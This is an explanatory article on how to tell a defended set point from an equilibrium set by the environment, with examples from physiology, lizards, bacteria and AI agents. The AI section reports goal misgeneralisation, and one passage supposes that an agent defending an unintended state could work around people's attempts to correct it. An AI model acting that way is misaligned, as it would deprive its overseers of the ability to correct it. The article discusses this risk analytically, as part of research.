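# How to tell a defended set point from an equilibrium set by the environment

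## What is the difference between a defended set point and a settling point?

A set point is a value that a system acts to restore when something pushes the quantity away from it. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees Celsius by turning a heater up when the air cools and down when it warms. A settling point is the value at which a quantity comes to rest because inflows and outflows balance. A lake's level is a settling point. Rain feeds the lake and a stream drains it, and the stream runs faster when the water is higher, so the level rises or falls until the two flows match, although nothing measures the water. A settling point moves when those flows change.

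*Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) compares body fat to a lake. A steady level needs only one flow that depends on the level and another that is independent of it. In the lake, the outflow depends on the depth, but the rainfall does not. If rainfall increases permanently, the water rises until the outflow matches it, then stays at the new level. In the simplest case, the water's height above the outlet is proportional to the rainfall: if two metres balance the usual rain, 50% more rain raises the water to three metres.

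The controlled variable is the quantity that an observer suspects the system is holding steady, here the air temperature or the water level. An effector is any means by which the system can change that variable, such as a heater, shivering, eating or the actions of an AI agent. Compensatory effort is a change in what the effectors do that opposes a disturbance, beyond what would happen passively. The stream lowers the lake by running faster after a storm, but this isn't compensatory effort because it happens only because deeper water flows out faster.

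Disturbances also come in two forms. A displacement changes the variable once and leaves the environment as it was, as when someone opens a window for five minutes or pumps some water out of the lake. A sustained disturbance is a lasting change in the environment that keeps affecting the variable, such as a cold winter or a wetter climate.

A brief disturbance does not reliably distinguish a defended set point from a settling point, because the system can return to its earlier state in both cases. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and a room has a heater but no thermostat. The heater runs at a constant power that keeps the room 10 degrees warmer than outside, so the room settles at 20. If someone opens the window briefly, the room cools and then drifts back to 20, as a room with a thermostat would. But if the temperature outside falls to zero and stays there, the room without a thermostat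 cools to 10 degrees, while the room with one stays near 20. Its heater has to put out twice as much heat because the gap between indoors and outdoors has doubled. This test can mislead if the heater is already at full power, because the room will then cool even though the thermostat is working.

Body weight can return to its old level after a diet without the body defending its fat, though an observer could easily mistake this for a defended set point. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70-kilogram person who eats and burns 12 megajoules of food energy a day. On a diet of 9 megajoules, the person loses weight. A smaller body burns less, so the loss slows, and it stops once expenditure has also fallen to 9. The person then goes back to eating 12 megajoules, and weight climbs until the body again burns 12, which happens at the original weight. The weight returned because the person resumed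 an old eating habit, and nothing compared the present amount of fat with a target.

The lake analogy only partly fits how people behave. In the Minnesota Experiment, a semi-starvation study that Keys and colleagues published in 1950, the subjects lost a quarter of their weight and then levelled off, much as the analogy predicts. When the restriction ended, however, they regained weight fast, apparently by overeating. Speakman and colleagues read this as a sign of active regulation. Their inference depends on the overeating, since a return to the old weight would have been weak evidence on its own.

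### Where the terms come from

The idea that living bodies defend their internal conditions is older than the term "set point". The physiologist Claude Bernard described the constancy of the internal environment in the nineteenth century, and Walter Cannon later introduced the word homeostasis. According to *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015), physiologists began to describe the separate regulatory mechanisms in the 1960s, after they had adopted control analysis from engineering. Gordon Kennedy had already proposed in 1953 that the brain regulates total body fat by comparing a signal from the fat with a target. *Gordon C. Kennedy and the Lipostatic Control of Eating* (Levitsky, 2016) recounts his experiments, some of which used only a handful of rats. The animals overate and grew fat after damage to one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base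 of the brain. Kennedy restricted their food until they returned to their weight before surgery, then let them eat freely, and they overate again. He concluded that the damage had upset the regulation of body fat. In 1975 Richard Keesey and Terry Powley applied the engineers' term "set-point" to Kennedy's target. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to fat mass, was discovered in 1994 and seemed to be the signal he had proposed.

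David Wirtshafter and John Davis introduced the term "settling point" in 1977, well before leptin was discovered, in a short paper that was essentially a thought experiment. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, sets out their argument. They described a system in which the appeal of food drives eating and rising body weight dampens that drive. Weight levels off and returns to that level if disturbed, although no part of the system holds a target. They then reviewed the evidence others had offered for set points. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus keep a lower weight and return to it after forced deviations, but stronger damping would have the same effect as a lowered target. Rats that are obese after damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, the kind of damage Kennedy studied, weigh no more than normal rats if their food tastes bad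 enough, which is easier to explain by a weaker drive to eat than by a target. Wirtshafter and Davis preferred the explanation with fewer parts, and thought that only the discovery of a neural process encoding the set point should justify adding one.

Geary remarked forty years later that nobody had yet discovered such a process. The parsimony argument is a good reason not to infer a stored target from stability alone, but a much weaker reason to believe that no target exists. Geary grants that a changed set point seems to be the simpler explanation for the trouble obese patients have in keeping weight off. The dispute continues, and Pennington Biomedical (2026), a research centre in Louisiana, called for further studies when it announced a new review of the rival models in January 2026.

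The dispute is partly about what "set point" means. Engineers use the term for a reference signal within the system, like the number on a thermostat dial. In Geary's phrasing, the set point is an input to the system and the settling point an output. But a body can defend a temperature without a reference signal. In *Rheostasis*, Mrosovsky (1990) describes how cold detectors could switch on heat production and warm detectors could switch on heat loss. The two responses balance at some temperature, and an animal built this way would resist both cooling and warming as if it had a reference signal. Mrosovsky therefore uses "set point" to describe what the system does, without assuming a particular mechanism. This sense is more useful to anyone who can only test a system from outside, where they can observe its effort but usually not a reference signal.

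The meaning of "settling point" has also changed. In Wirtshafter and Davis's 1977 system, a heavier rat has less drive to eat, so its behaviour changes with its weight. In the lake version of Speakman and colleagues, a heavier body just uses more energy. Geary lists Speakman and colleagues among the later authors who have misunderstood the original idea. The difference matters for testing because a rat in the 1977 system would show compensatory effort after a displacement, although its resting weight would still rise whenever the food improved. Such a rat has a weakly defended set point in Mrosovsky's descriptive sense but none in the engineers' sense. Defence therefore comes in degrees, and the lake version has none because it involves no compensatory effort.

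### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outcomes, and training gradually shapes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Suppose the trained agent ends up in the same state nearly every time. It may be pursuing that state, or it may be landing there because its training environment happened to lead there, in which case the state resembles the level of the lake.

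A finding that a set point is or is not defended applies only to the variable tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent was not controlling its distance from the coin, since it did nothing to reduce that distance once the coin was elsewhere. An observer could have thought otherwise during training, because every successful run closed that distance. The agent may have been defending another variable, such as its distance from the old location. Researchers could test this by pushing the agent away from that spot or blocking its usual route.

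In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two different goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour during training and different behaviour outside it. The same is true of defending a state and merely settling into it. In a new environment, an agent that defends a state can be expected to work around obstacles to reach it, which is a problem if the developers did not want that state, and the obstacles could include people's attempts to correct the agent. An agent that only settled into the state will stop reaching it when its surroundings change, which is a problem if the developers wanted it.

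Trained agents can have consistent preferences in new environments, and these preferences come from their training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents learned one target object and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then put each agent in 276 kinds of maze that contained two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had only rewarded reaching a single object, so it had not fixed these choices. When they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. A record of first arrivals cannot show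 whether an agent would return to an object after a push, or work harder when the path got longer, so the result leaves open whether any of these end states is defended.

Language models offer a less clear case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude left to talk to each other drift towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, a pattern it named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found that several models converge on it. "Attractor" means only that conversations tend to end up there. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns its partner's positive tone slightly intensified, and the effect compounds over the turns without either copy pursuing that end state.

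Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, come closer to a test because they changed the environment. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against other models, and measured where each conversation ended using a numerical representation of the text. Against its own copies, each model ended in a characteristic region, even without assigned debating sides. Debating a different model is a sustained disturbance, and it usually moved the endpoint. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the partner's own region and 1 means moving all the way there, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266.

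Haiku's low figure could reflect passive resistance rather than defence, just as a heavy boulder moves less than a light one under the same push. Haiku's endpoint also shifted sideways, in directions unrelated to the partner, by 0.734 of the distance between the two home regions, though some of this could be ordinary variation between runs. To argue for defence, one would have to find Haiku doing something in response to the partner's pull that it does not do otherwise.

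Effort of that sort is one kind of evidence that can distinguish a defended set point from a settling point. Another is comparison with an object that cannot regulate, like the room whose heater runs at constant power, which shows how much steadiness occurs without regulation. Agreement among effectors also helps. If an animal shivers, huddles and seeks out warm places, and stops all three at the same body temperature, passive flows are unlikely to explain the coincidence. The size and direction of the disturbance matter because some systems may respond only to large deviations. In the dual intervention point model of body weight, for example, strong regulation begins only above an upper boundary or below a lower one. Variation between animals, or between separately trained agents, can show how far the resting value depends on the surroundings and how far it depends on the individual.

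## Can the two be told apart by watching the variable alone?

It is usually easier to record a variable than to measure the effort behind it. An observer with a thermometer can log an animal's temperature for weeks without learning how hard the animal is working to keep it there. For the most part, though, a record of this kind cannot separate a defended set point from a settling point, and one equation is enough to see why:

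dx/dt = d − ax + u

Here x is the controlled variable and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The load d is a steady inflow. The leak a determines how fast x drains, and the loss grows with x, just as the stream runs faster when the lake is higher. The effort u is what the effectors add, or remove if u is negative. x stops changing when the three terms add to zero.

If nothing regulates x, then u is zero and x rests at d/a, which is a settling point.

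Under proportional control, effort depends on the present deviation from a reference value r, so u = K(r − x), where the gain K is the effort per unit of deviation. The variable then settles at (d + Kr)/(a + K), which is a weighted average of r and d/a, the value x would settle at without control. A higher gain moves this average closer to r.

Under integral control, effort u keeps changing as long as x deviates from r, according to du/dt = k(r − x), where k sets how quickly it changes. Effort is constant only when x equals r, so x can come to rest only at r, and the effort needed to hold it there is ar − d.

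Now let r = 10, a = 1, d = 10 and K = 9. All three systems rest at 10 with no effort, and they differ only once the environment changes.

| Environment | No regulation | Proportional control | Integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d = 10, a = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Higher load (d = 14, a = 1) | 14 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Faster leak (d = 10, a = 2) | 5 | 9.09 | 10 |

Displacing x and watching it return doesn't tell the two apart, because x returns to 10 with or without regulation. Suppose someone pushes x up to 12 and lets go. In the unregulated system, the deviation shrinks from 2 to 0.74 in one unit of time. Proportional control achieves the same reduction in a tenth of that time. Under integral control with k = 0.25, x falls past 10 to about 9.73, then climbs back to 10.

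How the variable returns is not much better as evidence. A fast return could mean strong regulation or a fast leak. An overshoot could mean the system built up effort during the deviation and then had to undo it, but a weight on a spring also overshoots.

### Why a small shift under load fits both accounts

The table seems to offer a clean test: raise the load and see how far x moves. But the test depends on knowing the leak. With the numbers above, the proportional controller obeys

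dx/dt = d − x + 9(10 − x) = (d + 90) − 10x

and this is also the equation of a system with no regulation, a leak of 10 and a load 90 units higher. That unregulated system rests at 100/10 = 10. Raise its load from 100 to 104 and it moves to 10.4, exactly as the regulated one does. The two records agree for every possible history of the load, so watching for longer or measuring more finely would not help.

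An extra load of size D moves the resting value by D/(a + K). An observer who knows D can work out the sum a + K, which is 10 in both systems here, but can't tell from the record of x how much of that sum is passive leak and how much is gain. To separate the two, the observer has to measure the effort or find out how fast x leaks without regulation.

Changing the leak solves this problem only if the observer knows the size of the change relative to the original leak. Doubling the leak lowers the regulated system's resting value from 10 to 9.09. It lowers the unregulated system's resting value from 10 to 5, because that system's leak rises from 10 to 20. If the observer instead adds one unit to each leak, both systems rest at 9.09. Shaving an animal's fur makes it lose heat faster, but the observer may not know by what factor.

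An unregulated variable can also be steadier than a regulated one. When the load rises by 4, the variable under proportional control with a gain of only 1 moves from 10 to 12, while the unregulated variable with the fast leak moves from 10 to 10.4. *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) gives a physical example, in which a thermostat controls the temperature of a water bath that holds an insulated flask of water. The flask's temperature varies less than the bath's, although the thermostat doesn't detect it.

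### A stored target and a constant push can be the same thing

The argument over body weight has a second ambiguity, which measuring effort would not remove. Geary supplies the equations that Wirtshafter and Davis left out of their 1977 paper. In their settling-point system, weight W changes at the rate g(s − hW), where s is the drive to eat, h is the strength of the feedback from weight, and g converts the net drive into weight gain. Weight levels off at s/h, so doubling an increase in s doubles the resulting weight gain, and doubling h halves the gain from a given increase.

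The rival set-point system compares the feedback signal with a reference r and multiplies the difference by a constant, here called c. The result adds to the drive s:

s + c(r − hW) = (s + cr) − chW

The left side describes a comparison with a target. The right side describes a settling-point system whose constant drive is larger by cr and whose feedback has strength ch instead of h, which is stronger whenever c is more than 1. The two sides are equal, so any record of weight that fits a linear set-point model with proportional control also fits a settling-point model.

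The same holds for effort in the running example, since 9(10 − x) = 90 − 9x. One device might compare x with a stored value of 10. Another might push with a force of 90, reduced by 9 for every unit of x. Both exert the same effort at every value of x, so even an observer who measured x and u perfectly would have to open the device to tell which one it was.

In Mrosovsky's descriptive sense of the term, both devices have a set point of 10 and defend it equally strongly. The ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to know whether the system stores a target. Wirtshafter and Davis had to argue from parsimony because the data on weight could not have distinguished the two models.

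The same difficulty arises with more elaborate data. Geary discusses a 2009 model of body weight in mice, by Tam and colleagues, that used settling-point control at most weights but switched to a set point with an integral term at very low weights, to capture how strongly mice resist dangerous weight loss. Geary replies that feedback might instead become much stronger at low weights, with no set point at any weight. The two explanations aren't exactly equivalent, because an integral term can remove an error that stronger feedback only shrinks. But to tell them apart this way, researchers would need to measure small residual errors in animals close to starvation.

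### Why a regulated variable stays displaced under load

Geary also reports an objection to set points that seems strong at first. Under a constant challenge, a proportional controller does not hold the variable at its set point. If an animal is never at its supposed set-point weight, there seems to be little reason to call that weight a set point.

Mitchell and colleagues use a tank of water to answer the equivalent objection for body temperature. The tank has two floats on levers. One opens an outlet valve when the water rises, and the other opens an inlet valve when it falls. Both valves are shut at the original level. If extra water pours in steadily, the level rises and the outlet opens wider until as much water leaves as enters. The water settles above its original level because only a raised float can hold the outlet valve open. With a steady leak, the water settles below its original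 level, where the inlet valve stays partly open. Once the disturbance ends, the water returns to its original level.

The load error is the deviation that remains while a load lasts. In the running example, a load of 14 produces a load error of 0.4. That deviation produces an effort of −3.6, which cancels most of the four extra units, and the remaining 0.4 leaks away because x is slightly higher. In the tank, the length of the levers between the floats and the valves determines the gain K. Raising K from 9 to 99 cuts the load error to 0.04, but no finite gain removes it, because without a deviation there would be no effort.

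People who get used to heat show the same effect of gain. They come to sweat more for each degree of warming, and Mitchell and colleagues note that their temperature then deviates less under the same heat load.

A variable can therefore move with its environment and still have a defended set point. The size of the movement is informative only when compared with how far the variable would have moved without regulation. The resting value also need not be the set point. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "set point" for the value at which an effector just begins to act, and call the value where the variable comes to rest the operating point. Mammals and birds always produce heat and must always get rid of some, so by this definition they never rest at their set point. The same thing can happen in the running model. With r = 9 and a permanent load of 19, the proportional controller rests at 10,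 just as it did with r = 10 and a load of 10. An observer who saw only x would put the set point at 10 in both cases.

The sodium concentration in blood plasma rises somewhat when people eat more salt. One can describe this as a fixed set point with a load error, or rearrange the same equations so that the set point itself rises with the load. Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017) prefer the rearranged version in *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* because it leaves no deviation to explain. Both versions predict the same concentrations, so as far as the sodium record goes, this is a choice of description.

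Feedback without memory leaves an error in real gene circuits as well as in theory. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (Sontag, 2025) describes engineered cells in which a protein represses its own production. The disturbance was the number of copies of the gene, which varies from cell to cell. With weak repression, the amount of protein rose almost in proportion to the number of copies. With strong repression, it rose roughly with the square root, so four times as many copies gave about twice as much protein. The theory predicts that stronger repression brings the response closer to a square root but never makes it flat.

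### What exact return under a lasting load shows

Integral control returns the variable to r while the disturbance is still there, because any remaining deviation would keep adding to the effort. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, describes this as effectively infinite gain for a deviation that never goes away. Biologists call the result perfect adaptation.

Under integral control, a variable can take a while to return to its set point. In the running model with k = 0.25, raising the load to 14 drives x up to 12.94 after two time units, before it starts to fall. By then the unregulated system has reached 13.46, and the proportional controller has long been settled at 10.4. An observer who stopped at that point would conclude that the integral controller barely regulated x. After the load change, x takes more than 12 time units to come back within 0.1 of its set point.

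The standard biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. If an experimenter adds a chemical attractant, the bacterium tumbles less for a few seconds and then returns to its usual rate, even though the attractant is still present. The tumbling rate recovers because the activity of a signalling pathway inside the cell returns to normal. The attractant suppresses that activity at the cell's receptors. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, mainly to inactive receptors, and the tags make them more active. Another enzyme removes tags, mainly from active receptors. Tags therefore accumulate while activity is below normal and stop accumulating when it recovers. The number of tags acts as a running total of past deviations, which an integral controller needs.

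Iglesias reports that adaptation remained exact in mutants with greatly altered amounts of the pathway's proteins. This matters more than the exactness itself, because a system could return exactly just because its parts happen to have the right strengths, but then altering those strengths should spoil the return. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that integral control is built into the leading model of the pathway, and argued that some form of it is necessary wherever exact return survives such changes.

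Failure to return exactly is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) measured the pathway's activity after adding various amounts of eight attractants. For all eight, recovery became less complete as the stimulus grew stronger. They attribute this to the receptors running out of places for methyl groups, since each has only four or five. The running model behaves the same way if its effort has a limit. If the integral controller can remove at most 3 units, a load of 14 leaves the variable at 11 with the controller stuck at maximum effort, which looks like a load error from outside.

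A variable that seems to return exactly to its earlier value may still be slightly off. Under the higher load, a proportional controller with a gain of 99 leaves the variable at 10.04, which an instrument accurate to a tenth of a unit would not distinguish from 10. In *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu derived six conditions for exact adaptation in a detailed model of the *E. coli* pathway, and found that the model could come very close even when some of them failed. An experiment can put an upper limit on the load error, and hence a lower limit on the gain, but it can't establish that the error is zero.

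Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, ran something close to the faster-leak test on a controller they had built. They gave *E. coli* two proteins that disable each other. They set the production of one, and the level of the controlled protein set the production of the other, so that the imbalance between the two added up any deviation from the set point over time. For comparison, they made cells in which this loop was cut. Then they switched on an enzyme that broke down the controlled protein. In the cells without the loop, its level fell by more than 40% in most of the conditions tested. In the cells with the loop it hardly changed, though this held only within a roughly threefold range of output. The comparison cells make the result convincing because they show that the enzyme was a large disturbance.

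Integral control also occurs where we wouldn't expect a controller. In the simplest textbook models of predators and prey, lynx multiply when there are more than a certain number of hares and die off when there are fewer, so the lynx population acts as the running total. If the hares' food supply improves, the long-run average number of hares stays the same and the number of lynx rises. By the definition used here, lynx and hares together defend a number of hares, although neither species is trying to.

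### How feedforward can imitate it

A system can also cancel a disturbance without measuring the variable, provided that it can sense the disturbance. This is called feedforward. Suppose the running model has a sensor for the load and applies the effort u = 10 − d. When d rises to 14, the effort becomes −4 and x rests at exactly 10. If the sensor lags by one time unit, x first rises to about 11.5 and then returns to 10, and the record is identical to that of an integral controller with a leak of 2 and k = 1.

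The imitation fails when the system does not sense the disturbance. If the load stays at 10 but the leak doubles, the sensor detects no change, so the effort stays at zero and x drops to 5. The imitation also depends on accurate calibration. If the effort cancels only 90% of the extra load, x rests at 10.4, the same value that proportional control gave. Reeves (2019) notes in *The engineering principles of combining a transcriptional incoherent feedforward loop* that engineers have to tune feedforward finely and typically use it only alongside negative feedback.

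Some feedforward circuits come even closer to a plain settling point. In the "sniffer", which Sontag (2008) analyses in *Remarks on Feedforward Circuits, Adaptation, and Pulse Memory*, a signal speeds up the production of a substance and, after a delay, its destruction. In the running model, the signal raises d and a by the same proportion. If both go up by 40%, x rests at 14/1.4, which is still 10. Nothing in the circuit compares x with a target or responds to a deviation in x. A lake's level would stay the same in a similar way if the lake got 40% more rain and its outlet carried 40% more water at any given depth.

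Biologists disagree about how robust such circuits are, apparently because they are considering different changes. Iglesias calls the adaptation of a similar circuit extremely robust, and its resting value does not depend on the signal, whatever the reaction rates are. But the resting value does depend on those rates, so a disturbance that alters one of them shifts it permanently. Sontag's 2025 article therefore rates feedforward as generally less robust than integral feedback. The 2008 paper points out that integral feedback is vulnerable too, because a disturbance to the part that keeps the running total will usually shift the resting value. A convincing test would therefore use several unrelated disturbances, including some that the system is unlikely to have a sensor for.

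A well-chosen disturbance can also reveal more from the variable itself. In a 2008 paper, Sontag suggests using a pulse, in which the signal is applied until the system adapts and then removed completely. Integral feedback returns the variable to its usual value, but the sniffer leaves it lower, because production stops at once while destruction continues for a while. With all the rates set to 1, the substance adapts to a level of 1 during the pulse and ends up at about 0.37 afterward, or 0.14 if the pulse was twice as strong. However, some feedforward systems also return to their usual value after a pulse, and the sniffer itself slowly recovers if the signal falls to a low level instead of to zero.

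A rhythmic disturbance can provide firmer evidence. Under fairly general conditions, a pure feedforward system eventually settles into the same rhythm as its input. If a system adapts to a constant input but responds to a rhythmic one only at, say, every second beat, it must contain negative feedback somewhere. Sontag's 2025 article applies this to a smell-sensing neuron in the worm *C. elegans*, which adapts to a constant odour but fails to keep time with rapid pulses of it, so the circuit must include feedback. The neuron's activity does not show whether the feedback exists to hold that activity steady or does so as a side effect of regulating something else.

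## What would the variable do if the system did not regulate it?

To judge how much of a variable's steadiness is due to regulation, an observer needs a null model, which is a prediction or measurement of what the variable would do if the system did not regulate it. Aoki and colleagues measured this in the bacteria whose control loop they had cut. Field biologists can't easily cut the loop in a wild animal, so lizard researchers had to find other null models, and used a beer can as an early one.

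Lizards produce little heat of their own and change their temperature mainly by moving between sun and shade. *Habitat Use* (Losos 2009) recounts that after a pioneering study in 1944, biologists widely believed that all lizards bask to regulate their temperature precisely. According to the lizard research blog Anole Annals, they often treated any difference between body and air temperature as evidence of regulation.

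In 1964, James Heath filled thirteen beer cans with tap water, left eleven in the sun and two in the shade, and compared their temperatures with published temperatures of lizards. The two were often similar, and the cans, like many lizards, were consistently warmer than the air. A can in the sun absorbs radiation, so it warms above air temperature without regulating anything. Heath therefore showed that being warmer than the air is not evidence that a lizard regulates its temperature. He could not show that lizards don't regulate, because he measured no lizards and his comparison was rough.

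A steady temperature can be misleading in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an Antarctic icefish whose core temperature varies less than a large mammal's. The fish lives permanently in seawater at a constant temperature below zero, and the temperature of a bottle of water in the same sea would be just as steady.

Large reptiles keep a steady body temperature partly through thermal inertia, because a heavy body takes a long time to warm or cool. Seebacher, Grigg and Beard (1999), in *Crocodiles as Dinosaurs*, studied wild crocodiles that weighed from 32 to 1,010 kilograms. The heavier the animal, the less its temperature varied over the day, as their mathematical model predicted. Behaviour also contributed. In winter the crocodiles often basked by day and spent the night in the water, and in summer they reversed the pattern. A record of one crocodile's temperature would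 not show how much of its steadiness came from its bulk and how much from its behaviour.

### Comparing lizards with copper models

*Evaluating temperature regulation by field-active ectotherms* (Hertz, Huey and Stevenson, 1993) set out a protocol for measuring temperature regulation in ectotherms, animals that get most of their heat from their surroundings. Many later studies of reptiles adopted it. Researchers record the body temperatures of active animals in the field. They also record operative temperatures, the temperatures that the animals would reach if they did not regulate. To do this, they usually put copper models of the animal at random places in the habitat. Finally, they measure the animals' preferred range in the laboratory, where an animal can move between warm and cool places. This range is usually the middle half of the temperatures that the animals choose (Blouin-Demers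 and Nadeau, 2005, *The Cost–Benefit Model of Thermoregulation Does Not Predict Lizard Thermoregulatory Behavior*).

The protocol then compares two averages. The first, db, is the average distance of the animals' temperatures from the nearest edge of the preferred range, where any temperature inside the range counts as zero. The second, de, is the same average for the copper models. The effectiveness of regulation is

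E = 1 − db/de

Suppose the preferred range is 30 to 32 degrees and five models read 24, 26, 28, 31 and 35. Their distances from the range are 6, 4, 2, 0 and 3, so the mean distance, de, is 3. Five lizards in the same place have temperatures of 29, 30, 31, 31 and 33, so their mean distance, db, is 0.4, and E, which is 1 − db/de, is about 0.87. E would be 1 if every lizard were inside the range and 0 if the lizards were, on average, as far from it as the models. It is negative if the lizards are further from the range than the models are.

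Losos describes how Paul Hertz used copper models to study two species of anole, a small lizard, in Puerto Rico. In many habitats, *Anolis cristatellus* spent more time in the sun than randomly placed models did and was warmer than the models' average. It basked more in January than in August and more at high elevations than at low ones, and its average temperature changed little between seasons or elevations. *Anolis gundlachi* basked no more than chance would predict, and its temperature did not differ significantly from the models' in any season or at any elevation.

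In lowland forest, the body temperature of *A. gundlachi* is often within its preferred range because the forest's temperature is too. Comparing only its body temperature with its preferences would therefore make it look like a good regulator. In high forests, where the surroundings are cooler, its temperature falls well below what it chooses in the laboratory. Its temperature in the wild is therefore a settling point, even though the species has a preference and can act on it when a warmer place is close by.

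Whether an animal counts as regulating also depends on what the null model leaves out. The South American lizard *Anolis nitens* lives in leaf litter and avoids basking, and its body temperature matches that of the air and ground where it sits, so by that comparison it is not regulating. But it picks relatively warm places to sit, which keeps it 1 to 3 degrees warmer than a lizard that chose its places at random. If choosing a place is one of the animal's effectors, the temperature beside the animal is the wrong null model because it already includes the effect of that choice.

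Blouin-Demers and Nadeau had concerns about the validity of E, so they used the difference de − db in their analysis instead. Because E is a ratio, it doesn't show how much the animals corrected. If the models average 10 degrees from the preferred range and the animals 2, E is 0.8. If the models average 1 degree and the animals 0.2, E is also 0.8, although the first animals corrected ten times as much. Where the habitat is nearly ideal, trivial differences can also change E greatly. With de at 0.2 and db at 0.3, E is −0.5, which would normally suggest that the animals avoid comfortable places, but a difference of a tenth of a degree could easily be chance.

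### Why heavy animals need a different null model

An operative temperature is the temperature of an object with the animal's size and shape but no capacity to store heat. This is a good enough approximation for a small lizard, but a heavy animal may leave a hot place long before its body reaches the temperature of a copper model there. Seebacher and Shine (2004), in *Evaluating thermoregulation in reptiles*, warn that operative temperatures can therefore greatly overstate the range of temperatures available to larger animals, which can lead researchers to seriously misinterpret their field data.

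The error can make an inert object look like a perfect regulator. Suppose the preferred range is 29 to 31 degrees, and copper models read 20 for half of the day and 40 for the other half, so their average distance from the range is 9 degrees. Any body heavy enough to stay near 30 all day, even a barrel of water, has an average distance of zero and therefore an E of 1.

The solution is to include the animal's thermal inertia in the null model. Seebacher and Shine derived corrections for body mass and speed of movement, and *Body temperature null distributions in reptiles with nonzero heat capacity* (2003) developed a method for large reptiles and applied it to American alligators. The calculation is difficult because, as Tracy, Christian and Tracy point out in *Evaluating thermoregulation in large reptiles*, the temperatures a large reptile can reach also depend on where it has recently been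 and on how its body controls the gain and loss of heat. But a null model that includes an animal's adjustments to its own heat flow already contains some of the regulation it is supposed to leave out.

Even small lizards may never reach equilibrium if they keep moving. Vickers and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *A Random Walk in the Park*, built a null model for two species of Australian skink by simulating a lizard that wanders at random. They laid out 100 temperature loggers over 100 square metres of ground and recorded every two minutes. The simulated lizard stayed put or stepped to a neighbouring square, and each second its temperature moved a little towards that of the ground beneath it:

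new temperature = ground + (old temperature − ground) × exp(−Kt)

Here t is the time step and K depends on body size. For these skinks K is 0.005 per second, so one at 30 degrees that steps onto ground at 40 degrees reaches about 32.6 degrees after a minute, whereas an object without heat capacity would reach 40 immediately.

At the hotter of the two sites, the simulated lizard sometimes exceeded the temperature that a real skink can survive. Living skinks there must have been avoiding lethal temperatures that they would have reached by wandering at random. At other times of day, real lizards did no better than the simulation. Vickers and Schwarzkopf take such a match to mean that the animal is putting little or no effort into regulation at that moment. It may have more urgent things to do, such as finding food, or a dominant rival may have driven it into a poor spot. A match with the null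 model is therefore evidence about how the animal behaves under the test conditions, but only weak evidence about what it would do if the stakes were higher.

### Comparing expected and observed variance

These methods for lizards need an independent measure of the preferred range, and for many systems nobody has one. The psychologist William Powers proposed a measure that works without a known preferred range. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), a person watches four cursors on a screen, each drifting up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle moves all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The person chooses one cursor and holds it as still as possible, and the experimenter has to find out which one.

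For each cursor, Powers compares the variance that the experimenter would expect with the variance observed. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and when two unrelated movements add together, so do their variances. The expected variance is therefore the variance due to the disturbance plus the variance due to the handle. The stability factor is

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

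Suppose the disturbance and the handle each have a variance of 100. If they moved independently, the cursor's variance would be 200. If its observed variance is only 4, S is 1 − √(200/4), or about −6.1. S is zero when the handle moves independently of the disturbance, and positive when the handle adds to the disturbance's effect. Powers found values of −4 to −9 for cursors that people were controlling. For cursors they were not controlling, S lay between −1 and +1 on short runs, where the handle and a disturbance can match by chance, and was close to zero on ten-minute runs.

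Mindreadings' *Nature of Control*, an online version of the task with a single cursor, uses a different null model, in which the person does nothing. Its stability score is the variation expected under that model divided by the observed variation, which in the example above is 100/4, or 25. If the person instead moves the handle at random, the cursor's variance rises to 200. Powers's S is then zero because the movements do not oppose the disturbance, but the online score is 0.5 because doing nothing would have kept the cursor steadier. Anyone who tests an AI agent faces a similar choice between comparing it with an agent that does nothing and one that acts at random.

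Neither measure requires the experimenter to know the target. Visitors to the online page are encouraged to hold the cursor about an inch to the right of its mark. Their average error is then large, but their stability score stays high because they are holding the cursor steady at a position they chose.

Powers's measure can distinguish the two systems that had identical records in the running example, the proportional controller with a leak of 1 and the unregulated system with a leak of 10. If the load varies slowly with a variance of 4, x has a variance of 0.04 in both systems. In the controller, the load alone would give x a variance of 4 and the effort alone would give it a variance of 3.24, so the expected variance is 7.24 and S is about −12. The unregulated system has no effort, and the load alone should give x a variance of 0.04, which matches its actual variance, so S is zero.

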